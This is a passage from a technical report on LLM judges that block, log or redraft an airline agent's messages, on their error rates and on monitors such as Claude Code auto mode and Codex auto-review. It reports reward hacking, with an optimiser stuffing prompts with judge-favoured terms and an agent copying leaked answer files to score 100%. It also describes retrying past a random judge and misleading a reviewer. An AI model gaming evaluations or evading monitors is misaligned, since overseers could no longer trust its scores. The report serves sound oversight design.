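| 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

The bottom row uses a rate from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a language model approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found at least one block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. At a rate of 0.4%, wrongful blocks alone would account for that 10% if each session had about 26 checked actions, though some of the team's blocks were presumably right.

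Errors in the same session often have the same cause, so the independence assumption is doubtful. If a judge wrongly fails messages that contain one of the agent's stock phrases, it may fail every message in some sessions and none in others. In the extreme case, only 10% of sessions would have a wrongful stop, but the judge would block every message in those sessions.

The harm done by blocking an action depends on what the agent can do next. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards for agents that run commands on a computer. One safeguard was an LLM judge that checked every command the agent issued for 300 harmless tasks. When the agent had one attempt at each task, the judge blocked 44 commands and the share of tasks completed fell from 57.3% to 50.0%. When the agent had up to five turns, the judge blocked 176 commands, but completion fell by almost the same amount, from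 65.3% to 57.7%, probably because the agent could often try another command after a block.

The argument that false fails accumulate is therefore strongest when the judge checks many actions and each stop ends the session. With a 10% false-fail rate, a courtesy judge that checked every message would wrongly stop many sessions. If it checked only refusals, of which there are perhaps one or two per session, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 10% to 19%.

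### Why most "fail" verdicts can be wrong

Suppose that 2% of the airline's refusals are misleading, or 20 out of 1,000. The judge marks 15 of those 20 "fail", along with 98 of the 980 good refusals. So only 15 of its 113 "fail" verdicts (13%) are right. The share was 48% at the 10.8% failure rate estimated earlier. It is lower here because there are 49 good refusals for every misleading one.

Serious violations are usually rare, so this problem will affect most systems that block actions on a judge's verdict. But a verdict that is right 13% of the time can still be worth checking if the airline can do so in a minute and a real violation could cause serious harm.

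### Verdicts that vary

An inconsistent judge can give identical cases different verdicts. An airline's agent might send two passengers the same refusal under the same booking conditions, and the judge might pass one and fail the other. Neither passenger is affected if the verdicts only go into a monthly average, but if a failing verdict blocks the message, only one passenger has to wait, and the airline can give no reason for the difference.

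A person can review an appeal against a blocked message even if the judge would reach a different verdict on another run. The reviewer needs to see the message, the evidence and the judge's reasons to decide whether the block was right, and the airline can store all of these.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for safer agents in which one layer decides whether current conditions permit the agent to act. This layer must return a deterministic yes or no to preserve an audit trail. The paper still describes the layer's reliability as a probability, because some of its answers will be wrong over many cases.

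Non-determinism alone is therefore a poor reason not to let a judge block actions. Im's judge was highly repeatable and still passed all 11 forbidden writes. By contrast, suppose a check made random errors on 1% of good cases and 1% of bad ones, and 2% of refusals were bad. About two-thirds of its "fail" verdicts would be right, and the airline would have good reason to act on them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes ways to set a monitor's threshold to control its risk of error, either on average or with high probability.

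Because a judge's verdicts vary randomly, an agent can get a bad message past a gate by retrying. If the judge has an independent 25% chance of passing the message each time, the chance that it gets through in three attempts is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. A system can prevent this by returning the recorded verdict when the agent resubmits the same text, as in the hotel-booking contract of Ciliberto and colleagues. A reworded message may be better and needs a new verdict, so the system must also limit the number of attempts.

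### Qualities that belong to a whole session

Fred Schneider worked out in 2000 what a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it. As Xiao and colleagues explain his result, a monitor that halts a run at the first action that breaks a policy enforces a *safety property*. In this technical sense, a rule G is a safety property if every violation becomes final at some point during the run. If a trajectory τ breaks G, then

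there is an opening part u of τ such that, for every continuation v, the trajectory uv also breaks G.

One such rule is that the agent must authenticate a customer before changing a booking. If the agent changes the booking without authentication, nothing it does later can undo the violation, but a gate can stop the change just before it happens.

Courtesy over a whole session doesn't have this form, because the agent can follow a curt line with an apology. A monitor that stops the session at the curt line also stops sessions that would have recovered, and a monitor that waits until the end to be sure can't stop anything.

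Whether a gate can enforce a requirement may depend on how the airline words it:

| Requirement | When a violation becomes final | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is courteous over the session as a whole | At the end of the session | No |
| No message contains an insult | When the agent sends the insult | Yes |
| The passenger leaves with no false belief | When the passenger leaves | Not reliably, because the passenger can leave at any time |
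| No message says anything false about the booking | When the agent sends the false statement | Yes |

The stricter wordings also change what counts as good behaviour. An agent that makes a false statement and corrects it a moment later breaks the last requirement but not the one above it. The people who labelled Im's episodes chose to forgive such slips, so an airline that wanted to enforce the last requirement would need new ratings.

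This is a sound argument against a gate for overall courtesy, even if the judge never makes a mistake. It doesn't apply to single false statements. Schneider's result doesn't make an inaccurate judge usable either, because it assumes the monitor can tell when an action breaks the rule.

### Delay

A gate delays every action it checks, including the good ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a judge running on the researchers' own hardware took about 46 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for a set of fixed rules. Another model they tested took 460 milliseconds. Judging a long record takes much longer. AgentPex took 139 seconds per session.

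*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a safeguard for agents' tool calls, sets a target of one millisecond for the median rule check and excludes the LLM judge from that target. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their layers of checks may be too slow for systems that must react quickly, and limit their proposal to agents that have time to plan.

A passenger in a chat already waits for the agent to write, so an extra second before a refusal would matter little. Delay is therefore a weak objection to judging a single message that could leave someone without a ticket, though it is a serious objection to judging every step of a long task.

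### When a doubtful verdict is worth obeying

Let H be the harm that a block prevents when the agent really has violated the requirement, and C the cost of a wrongful stop. After a "fail" verdict, blocking is better than letting the action through if

P(violation | fail) × H > P(no violation | fail) × C

Dividing both sides gives the ratio of harm to cost that would justify a block:

H / C > P(no violation | fail) / P(violation | fail)

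If 2% of refusals are bad, the right-hand side is 98 / 15, or about 6.5. The harm prevented must therefore be more than about 6.5 times the cost of a wrongful stop. The required ratio changes quickly with the base rate:

| Share of refusals that are bad | Share of "fail" verdicts that are right | Harm must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 133 |
| 2% | 13% | 6.5 |
| 10.8% | 48% | 1.1 |

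Suppose a misleading refusal causes one passenger in five to lose a 400-euro ticket, so the average harm is 80 euros. If an employee reads each blocked message within a minute and either corrects it or sends it on, a wrongful stop might cost 4 euros. The ratio of harm to cost is then 20, and the airline should block the message. If a block instead ends the chat and the passenger has to phone, a wrongful stop might cost 15 euros. The ratio falls to 5.3, and the airline should let the message through, even though the judge and the harm are the same.

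H must include only the harm that the block prevents. If the employee misses half of the misleading messages, H falls to 40 euros and the first ratio falls to 10.

The required ratio of 6.5 is also uncertain, because the airline measured the judge on only 200 refusals. Given the plausible ranges for the two error rates, it could be anywhere from about 3 to 12. A ratio of 20 is above that range, but 5.3 is inside it.

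An average over all "fail" verdicts can hide a better threshold, as the earlier score thresholds of 50 and 70 show. At a 2% base rate, blocking messages that score 70 or more is justified if the harm is at least about 1.9 times the cost, while blocking those that score between 50 and 70 requires a ratio of about 12. An airline with a ratio of 7 would gain something by blocking all messages that score 50 or more, but it would gain more by blocking only those that score 70 or more.

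The judge's verdict also stops affecting the decision if bad refusals are harmful enough. Among 1,000 refusals, the judge passes 882 good ones and 5 bad ones. If sending a bad refusal does more than about 176 times as much harm as holding back a good one (882 / 5), the airline should hold back even the refusals that the judge passes.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) applies an equivalent rule to models that review computer code. A system should reject a change when the probability of a fault is at least C / (H + C), where H is the harm from accepting a bad change and C is the harm from rejecting a good one. The threshold is 50% if both errors are equally bad and about 9.1% if accepting a bad change is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. Vaughan (2026), in an article of the same name, reports that every version of the system rejected every change at the ten-to-one ratio,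 because the models couldn't separate good changes from bad ones well enough to justify accepting any.

That work also recommends keeping the costs out of the model's risk estimate. A change in costs should move the threshold, but it doesn't make a fault more likely. The airline should therefore have the judge score the message and let code use the score to decide whether to block it. Telling the judge that mistakes are expensive could change its scores in ways the airline hasn't calibrated.

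At a 2% base rate, the average gain per checked refusal is 0.015H − 0.098C. If the harm (H) is 80 euros and a wrongful stop (C) costs 4 euros, the gain is about 81 cents. The gate is worth running if the delay and the extra model call together cost less than that.

### What Im's gates achieved

Im's experiment shows how a gate can fail even when there are many forbidden writes to prevent. Without gates, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes, or 11.1%. Nearly all were in the airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail.

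The gates used GPT-4.1 mini to check whether the evidence supported each proposed database write. The mildest of the three gated set-ups recorded a failed check but let the write go ahead. The next gave the agent up to two chances to revise a rejected write, then let the last version go ahead. Only the strictest set-up blocked a write that still failed, and it then ended the episode.

Im paired episodes of the same task, one run under the strictest set-up and the other with no gates. In the table, a decision is right if the agent wrote to the database when the task called for it and left it alone otherwise. Each number counts the pairs in which the event happened in only one of the two episodes.

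| Tasks and agent model | Forbidden write: only without gates | Forbidden write: only with gates | Right decision: only without gates | Right decision: only with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 14 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 11 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 2 | 19 | 10 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for eight tests. Across all rows, there were 6 fewer forbidden writes and 30 fewer right decisions with the gates, so the agent must have failed to make a required write in 36 more episodes. These totals may be largely chance, but if they reflect a real effect, the gates are worthwhile only if a forbidden write does more than six times the harm of a missing one.

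Im traced two of the retail failures to the evidence the checking model received. To save space, the software sent it only the last 20 messages and cut each one to 800 characters. If the result was still longer than 6,000 characters, the software kept only the last eight messages.

In one episode, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, so the checking model never saw it. The model rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing in the conversation confirmed that the order was still pending, and the system ended the episode. In the other episode, the software had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. After three rejections, the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return. The LLM judge that scored the finished episodes passed both, even though neither customer got what they asked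 for.

In retail, 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. That fits the worse outcomes in retail, but Im didn't measure how many of the lost decisions truncation caused, or repeat the experiment with the fault fixed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a well-built gate could achieve.

The airline should measure the gate as it will run in the live software. The judge's 10% false-fail rate was measured on refusals with complete evidence. If the live software cuts the booking record short, the real rate could be much higher. Im's two episodes show that such errors can repeat until the agent abandons a valid request.

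### Systems that block on a model's verdict

Some products make blocking the default even for soft qualities. LiteLLM is software that passes requests from applications to language models. Its *LLM-as-a-Judge* documentation describes a judge that scores each response from 0 to 100. In the documentation's example, helpfulness counts for 60% of the score and a professional, polite tone for 40%. If the total is below 80, the user gets an error instead of the response. A response that scores 100 for helpfulness and 45 for tone would total 78, so a correct answer could be blocked because it was brusque.

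LiteLLM's default of blocking responses that fail is hard to justify for a requirement like courtesy, where a failure does little harm but a block deprives the user of the whole answer. The documentation doesn't give the error rates needed to calculate whether blocking is worthwhile. LiteLLM returns the judge's score and reasons for each criterion with the error, which would help with an appeal, and a developer can change one setting to log failures instead of blocking them. It can also save time by running the judge in parallel with the main model, but only when judging the user's request, because the judge can't read a response until the model has written it.

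A gate also needs a rule for when the judge fails. If LiteLLM's judge fails or returns an unreadable verdict, LiteLLM lets the response through. Yang's system sends the action for review instead. The airline could reasonably use the first rule when the judge is checking clarity and the second when the action is irreversible.

*CARE* gives the judge a much smaller role. Fixed rules check each command's structure, purpose and file paths, then allow the command, deny it or mark it as uncertain. The judge reviews an uncertain command only if the rules found no strong evidence of danger. In a test with 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, the system consulted the judge on 23 of the 549.

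| Safeguard | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge on every command | 67.3% | 11.25% | 45.9 ms |
| Fixed rules, blocking every uncertain command | 75.9% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| Fixed rules, with the judge for uncertain commands | 75.9% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

The judge's only effect was to release three safe commands that the rules alone would have blocked. That improvement is too small to be statistically significant, so the test shows mainly that the fixed rules were good. But the arrangement limits the harm from the judge's errors, because any command it wrongly fails would have been blocked without it. Only a false pass can make things worse. In Yang's system the judge also sees only ambiguous cases, but the system keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, so a false fail can block an action that would otherwise have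 been allowed.

About 40% of the commands in that test were dangerous, a far higher share than most agents would issue. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 8% of the commands the full system blocked would be dangerous.

Anthropic gives error rates for auto mode, in which a model blocks actions throughout ordinary use. Auto mode first allows actions that are plainly safe, such as reading files. The rest get a quick yes-or-no check, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags.

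| | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Missed, of 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most of the wrongful blocks but causes more misses. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 27%.

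If one action in 1,000 overreached, only about 17% of these blocks would be right, but they could still be worthwhile if the harm they prevented was at least about five times as bad as a wrongful stop. Anthropic's examples of harm include deleting remote code branches and attempting to change a production database. After a wrongful stop, the agent usually has to retry once, because it receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

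*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most actions need no judge because they stay inside a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can read, change and connect to. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and a model reviewed the other 720. It denied seven, and the agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions. However, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer, and they warn that it does not guarantee security.

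Both sets of figures come from the companies that sell the systems, and other cases can give very different results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the actions it was responsible for checking, auto mode's classifier reportedly missed 70.3% of those that overreached and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. At those rates, it blocks both kinds of action about equally often, so a block isn't useful evidence that an action overreached. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification, so the exact figures need caution. Anthropic itself reports that most of the misses it examined came from misjudging consent, for example by taking "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An airline should also expect trouble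 with qualitative questions like this.

Bensalem and colleagues make the theoretical case for relying on fallible checks. They propose three layers for agents such as care robots. One checks the plan against the user's instructions and policy, one checks whether the surroundings permit it, and one controls the robot's movements. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three hold is at least

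p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If the probability for each layer is 99%, the combined probability is at least 97%, even if the layers' failures are related. A system can therefore have a useful guarantee without any layer being perfect. But Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly for language-model agents, because each step depends on the earlier ones and the models change. Their guarantee also covers only safety. A system that blocked everything would satisfy it, so an airline would also need a limit on wrongful stops.

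### Grave harms that need interpretation

Some harms are too serious to catch only after the message has gone out, even though predicting them takes judgment. For these, the airline can require a person's approval, or find a condition that code can check and that covers most of the harm.

Human approval can be less safe than a judge because people who approve many harmless requests stop reading them. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later experiment in which an outside company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Participants stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share that participants caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

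The participants were using a coding agent, and reviewing requests distracted them from their work. An airline employee whose job is to check messages would probably do better. But if 2% of refusals are bad and the judge sends that employee every message it fails, 87% of what they read will be fine, and they too may learn to approve without thinking. Human approval works best for a small number of decisions with serious consequences. The reviewer should see the booking and the policy as well as the message, so that they can check the facts.

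A deterministic proxy is a condition that code can check in place of the quality the airline cares about. The worst misleading refusal is telling a passenger that they can't cancel a booking when they can. Code already works out which rules block each request, so it can hold any refusal when no rule blocks the request. This would keep the false message from reaching the business-class passenger in the earlier example, without needing a judge to recognise it as false.

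This proxy misses a refusal that is right but badly explained, such as one that wrongly says the passenger can never get a refund. The airline can make these errors less common by having code write the sentence that gives the reason and letting the agent write the rest. It could also borrow from *CARE* and have code hold a refusal if the agent's recorded reasons don't match the rules that block the request. The judge could then release the refusal if the message itself was accurate. But with a false-pass rate of 25%, the judge would release about a quarter of the bad refusals that code had caught, so a person should decide the most serious cases.

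Many requirements have no good proxy. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined whether Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce the security rules that developers write in its instruction files. An automatic classifier labelled 16.6% of the rules as having a matching control, and human labels suggested that even this was too high. The classifier often counted a rule as enforceable because a control could block the command or file the rule mentioned, even though the control couldn't express the whole condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a permission pattern doesn't inspect.

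A proxy can also block too much, so the cost rule applies to it as well. If the airline held every refusal containing the word "never", it would catch "Economy tickets can never be cancelled", but it would also stop "You never added insurance to this booking", which may be true and what the passenger needs to know.

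## Using soft verdicts: warnings, repair, human review and release decisions

A "fail" verdict can be useful even if it doesn't block the message. The airline can respond in several ways, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Response to a "fail" verdict | What the airline loses if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing |
| Tell the agent | An unnecessary apology or explanation |
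| Ask the agent for a redraft | A short delay, and perhaps a worse message |
| Send the case to a person | A few minutes of staff time |
| Hold back the next release | Weeks without an improved agent |

It makes sense to choose the response that takes the least effort and still prevents or repairs the harm. If the agent writes a curt sentence, a log entry is usually enough. If it tells a passenger something false about a ticket, the correction has to reach the passenger before the flight leaves.

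### Logging the verdict and telling the agent

Logging suits lapses that each do little harm. It is also the default in Bhardwaj's software, which reports a soft violation but corrects it only if a developer adds code to do so.

Logging helps only if someone reads the log, so the airline can make one person responsible for each predicate and set a failure rate above which that person must investigate. If the judge grades 250 refusals a week and normally fails 17% of them, chance alone will push the weekly rate above 22% about once a year, so 22% is a workable threshold.

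The investigator then has to work out what to change. Song suggests comparing the failure with the written rules and the test scenarios. If a rule and a scenario both cover the situation, the team fixes the agent or its data. If only a rule covers it, the team adds a scenario. If the rule is unclear or missing, its owner rewrites it. The judge may also be wrong, in which case the airline can use the refusal as an example for tuning the judge's prompt.

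Telling the agent about a verdict means adding a note to its context for the next turn, such as "your last message may have sounded abrupt". This works for courtesy, because the agent can soften its tone, but it works badly for a misleading refusal, because the passenger may leave before the next turn. The note should be tentative, since one in ten good messages will trigger it.

These notes must not reach a judge that later reads the session, because they could sway it, as the false expert notes did in the experiment by Brown and colleagues.

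### Asking for a redraft

In a redraft, the agent receives the judge's objection and rewrites the message before the passenger sees it. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the corrective prompt lists the failed rules and how to recover, and the agent gets one retry per turn. For the predicate to stay soft, the airline has to send some version of the message once the retries run out, because withholding it would turn the redraft into a gate.

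Redrafting helps only if it fixes more bad messages than it spoils good ones. Suppose a redraft fixes 60% of the bad refusals it is applied to and spoils 5% of the good ones. With the judge calibrated earlier (a false-pass rate of 25% and a false-fail rate of 10%), the results for 1,000 refusals would be roughly these:

| Bad refusals before | Fixed | Good refusals spoiled | Bad refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
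| 100 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Redrafting makes things worse when there are fewer than about 11 bad refusals per 1,000. An airline whose agent keeps improving may reach a point where it should stop asking for redrafts, or ask only when the judge's score is very high. The two rates in this example are invented. To find its own rates, the airline would need people to grade originals and redrafts without knowing which is which.

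Redrafting also needs a firm limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The contracts it proposes give each task separate budgets for resources such as tokens, time and iterations, and end the task when any budget runs out. For a soft predicate, reaching the limit should end the redrafting but not the conversation.

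### What Bhardwaj's recovery guarantee promises

Bhardwaj defines how much failure a contract tolerates with three numbers, p, δ and k. Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard rules that the agent satisfies at step t, and C_soft(t) the share of soft rules. A session runs from step 0 to step T and starts with its preconditions met. The agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract if both of these are true:

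P[ C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t ] ≥ p

P[ whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a step t′ from t to min(t + k, T) at which C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ p

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, at least 95% of sessions must be free of hard violations. In at least 95% of sessions, whenever more than a tenth of the soft rules fail at once, the agent must bring that share back to a tenth or less within three steps. If more than a tenth fail in the last message, the agent has no time to recover, so the lapse counts against it.

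δ applies to a share of the rules, so every rule counts equally. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, the agent could break the same rule at every step without ever having to recover, even if that rule forbids misleading refusals. The airline should give its more important soft rules their own conditions with δ = 0.

Bhardwaj then calculates what recovery is worth. If the agent complies at each step with probability q, and recovery repairs a violation with probability r, the chances of getting through T steps are

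without recovery: q^T

with recovery: at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

The second formula comes from adding up the chances of an unrepaired violation at each step. Each chance is (1 − q)(1 − r), so the chance of at least one such violation in T steps is at most T times that. In Bhardwaj's example, q is 0.99, T is 100 and r is 0.95. Without recovery, the agent complies at every step in 36.6% of sessions. With recovery, at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%, of sessions have no unrepaired violation.

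The 36.6% figure depends on the steps being independent. If lapses cluster in a few difficult conversations, many more sessions will have none. In the extreme case, if all the lapses fall in 1% of sessions, the other 99% need no recovery. The 95% bound doesn't depend on independence, as long as recovery repairs 95% of lapses. The example may therefore exaggerate how much recovery adds.

The calculation also assumes that the software detects every violation and raises no false alarms. Neither is true of the airline's judge. If the judge misses a quarter of the violations, recovery repairs only 0.75 × 0.95, or 71%, of them, and the guarantee falls from 95% to 71%. The judge also wrongly fails one compliant step in ten, so 100 compliant steps trigger about ten needless repairs. If one in 50 of those repairs spoils a good message, the guarantee falls further, to about 51%.

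Bhardwaj's live tests don't show how large r is in practice. In 12-turn sessions, the reported recovery rate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. But GPT-5.2 averaged 15.7 soft violations per session. In another experiment, the reported recovery rate was also 100% for contracts with no soft rules, where there was nothing to recover from.

The same experiment compared contracts with and without recovery on four models. Each model's soft compliance was identical to three decimal places in both conditions. This may be because the software scores each reply before any repair. Bhardwaj's description of the monitor implies this, but in the description of the experiments, the repaired reply replaces the original for scoring. Either way, the figures are no evidence that redrafting improved the replies.

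### Sending the case to a person

Human review suits serious harm that can still be reversed for a while, because a reviewer can phone the passenger, correct a false statement or offer compensation. The harm from a misleading refusal can usually be reversed only until the flight departs, so reviewers should take the earliest departures first among cases of similar risk.

Staff time is the main constraint. If one refusal in ten is bad, the lower of the two thresholds considered earlier, a score of 50 or more, flags about 156 refusals per 1,000, and about half of them are bad. The higher threshold, 70 or more, flags 67, and about three-quarters are bad. If staff can read only 67 cases per 1,000 refusals, the higher threshold gives them about 50 bad ones, while reading 67 of the 156 at random would find about 33.

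If a review queue receives 156 cases for every 1,000 refusals and can handle only 67 of them, the backlog grows by 89 each time, and some passengers will hear back after their flight has left. An agent can also overload the queue by escalating requests it could have handled itself. Song calls these avoidable abstentions and limits them, taking the queue's capacity into account, so that an agent can't pass its safety tests by escalating everything.

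As with the reference set, reviewers should record their own verdict before seeing the judge's. They should also read a random sample of refusals that the judge passed.

Some remedies, such as a refund outside the normal rules, need a person's approval. Song recommends automated tests to check that the software stops before taking such an action, and that it then responds correctly whether the person approves or rejects it.

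### Comparing two versions of the agent

At the airline's estimated failure rate of 10.8%, a single "fail" verdict is right only about half the time. The judge is more useful for comparing two versions of the agent over many sessions. If the judge has the same false-pass rate a and false-fail rate b for both, the difference between the judged failure rates f₁ and f₂ is

f₁ − f₂ = (1 − a − b)(θ₁ − θ₂)

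where θ₁ and θ₂ are the real failure rates. The false alarms that inflate both judged rates largely cancel out, and the judge's errors only shrink the real difference. They can't reverse it unless the judge is worse than random guessing.

Suppose the judge fails 17% of 1,000 sessions from the new version and 21% of 1,000 from the old one, with one refusal in each session. The standard error of the difference is

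√(0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) ≈ 1.75 points

so the gap of 4 points is about 2.3 standard errors. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the versions were equally good. Dividing by 1 − a − b, which is 0.65, gives an estimated real improvement of about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, without allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

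That uncertainty matters much less for comparing two agents than it did for a single corrected rate, where the false-fail rate was the largest source of error. An airline may still be able to tell which of two agents is better even if it can't tell whether an agent's real failure rate is 5% or 15%.

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. If both had a real failure rate of 10.8%, but the old version's style raised the judge's false-fail rate from 10% to 14.5%, the judged rates would still be 17% and 21%. To detect a difference in false-fail rates that small, the airline would need people to rate more than 400 good refusals from each version. A precaution that takes less work is to have people read a sample of the sessions in which the two versions got different verdicts on the same request.

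This requires running both versions on the same stored requests, as Song recommends. Using the same requests also makes the comparison more precise, because easy and difficult requests affect both versions equally. The airline can then apply McNemar's test, described earlier for reworded questions, to the requests whose verdicts differ between the two versions.

### Combining coded checks with a judge

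The airline's release decision has to take account of both code and the judge. Wahi and Song each propose a way to combine them.

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, automatically improves an agent's prompt. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, another drafts a change and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft against a rubric. None of them can edit the prompt or run a test. A fourth component, the Orchestrator, does both. If S is the current prompt and p is the proposed change, the system applies p only if

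M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

where M(p) is 1 if the change passes fixed mechanical checks and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The checks reject a change that adds too many examples or edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or alters the output format. After applying the change, the Orchestrator tests the new prompt, written S ⊕ p, and keeps it only if the pass rate R has not fallen:

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

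A change that fails the mechanical checks is rejected even if the Teacher approves it. The Teacher can also reject a change that passes the checks, and the drafting model then has up to three attempts to produce a version the Teacher approves.

Song applies a similar rule to the agent's sessions. A session passes only if it satisfies every coded check and a calibrated judge passes it. In both designs, the judge can reject something that the code accepts but can't overturn a rejection by the code. For the airline, a session with a forbidden cancellation fails even if the agent handled it politely.

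In PROCTOR, a wrong "fail" verdict leads to another draft or, at worst, the loss of a useful change to the prompt, while in Song's method it lowers the pass rate that determines whether the agent can be released.

Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds of changes. In six of the 13, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate. One change lowered it from 88.9% to 33.3%, probably from eight passes to three, since the only test suite with that starting rate has nine cases. The suites are small, but these six results support Wahi's decision to test a change after the Teacher approves it. The total of 13 is a less reliable measure of the automatic checks, because it includes the prompt whose rubric an optimiser had deleted, and Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught that deletion.

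Mechanical checks can also be wrong. The instructions that Wahi's models follow allow four edits and three examples per round, but the checks normally reject more than two edits or more than one example. This mismatch seems to have caused two of the rejections.

Running the cheap checks first also saves money. In one run, the three models used about 15,000 tokens in total, while testing the agent used about 45 million.

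### Repeated trials and pass^k

Song's release rule uses *pass^k*, a measure from *τ-bench* of whether the agent succeeds every time. For a given scenario, the team runs each test case k times, and *pass^k* is the share of cases that pass all k trials. The similarly named *pass@k* counts a case as passed if any trial succeeds, so it measures what the agent can do at its best.

Song recommends three to five trials. If trials are independent, an agent that passes 95% of them has a pass^5 of 0.95⁵, or 77%. To reach a pass^5 of 95%, Song's example target for quality rules, it would have to pass about 99% of individual trials.

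Song applies this target, and the 100% target for safety rules, to each scenario separately, because a better overall score can hide a serious fault. In an invented example, editing the prompt of an agent that moderates product reviews raises its overall accuracy, but the agent then approves three reviews that contain personal data, so Song's method blocks the release.

Judge errors can make the quality target impossible to reach. The next table shows how often the airline's judge would pass all five trials if its errors were independent:

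| The five refusals | Correct result | Chance that the judge passes all five |
|---|---|---|
| All good | Pass | 59% |
| Four good, one misleading | Fail | 16% |
| All misleading | Fail | 0.1% |

Requiring a pass on all five versions of a refusal makes the judge much less likely to accept a bad agent. But with a 10% false-fail rate and independent errors, even a perfect agent would score only about 59%, far below the 95% target. If the judge made the same mistake on all five versions, a perfect agent would score 90% and still fail. With independent errors, the false-fail rate would have to be about 1% or less for a perfect agent to reach 95%.

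The airline therefore shouldn't apply the 95% target directly to its judge's verdicts. It can have people read every failed case before the result counts, though even with a perfect agent they would have to read about 82 cases in a test set of 200. If that is too many, it can drop the fixed target for judged rules and require only that the new version does no worse than the current one on the same cases.

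Indeterminate verdicts also need a clearer rule. Song's template leaves them out of the pass rate for quality rules, but the formula for pass^k counts only trials that pass. One indeterminate verdict in five trials would therefore fail the whole case. If the judge can't decide on 5% of trials, about 23% of cases will have at least one such verdict. Leaving out those cases would shrink the test set by the same share, and leaving out only the affected trials would make those cases easier to pass. It would be better to supply the missing evidence and judge the trial again, or have a person decide.

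### What happens when a team optimises against the judge

The comparison of 17% with 21% is least reliable when the airline has used the judge's verdicts to improve the agent. Trying many prompts and keeping those that score best tends to select prompts that score well because of the judge's mistakes.

Wahi describes a production system in which an agent checked documents for compliance problems and a judge assessed whether it had explained each problem correctly. The judge favoured explanations that used certain standard terms. An optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems.

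PROCTOR's final test would not have caught this by itself. It keeps a change if the pass rate doesn't fall, and here the pass rate came from the judge that the optimiser had learned to satisfy. The Teacher might have flagged the repetitive wording, but it is also a language model.

In another case, the agent could open files left over from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, it copied the answer to each one and scored 100%. Without file access, it scored 68.1%. The same thing happened on five other test suites, where the agent scored between 35.3% and 88.9% without file access.

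The perfect score exposed the agent because one of the 47 cases was faulty. It expected the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do from an honest reading of the text. Wahi now deliberately puts such cases, called canaries, into test suites and investigates any agent that passes one. A canary detects leaked answers but doesn't detect an agent that uses wording the judge tends to reward, because that agent can still fail the canary.

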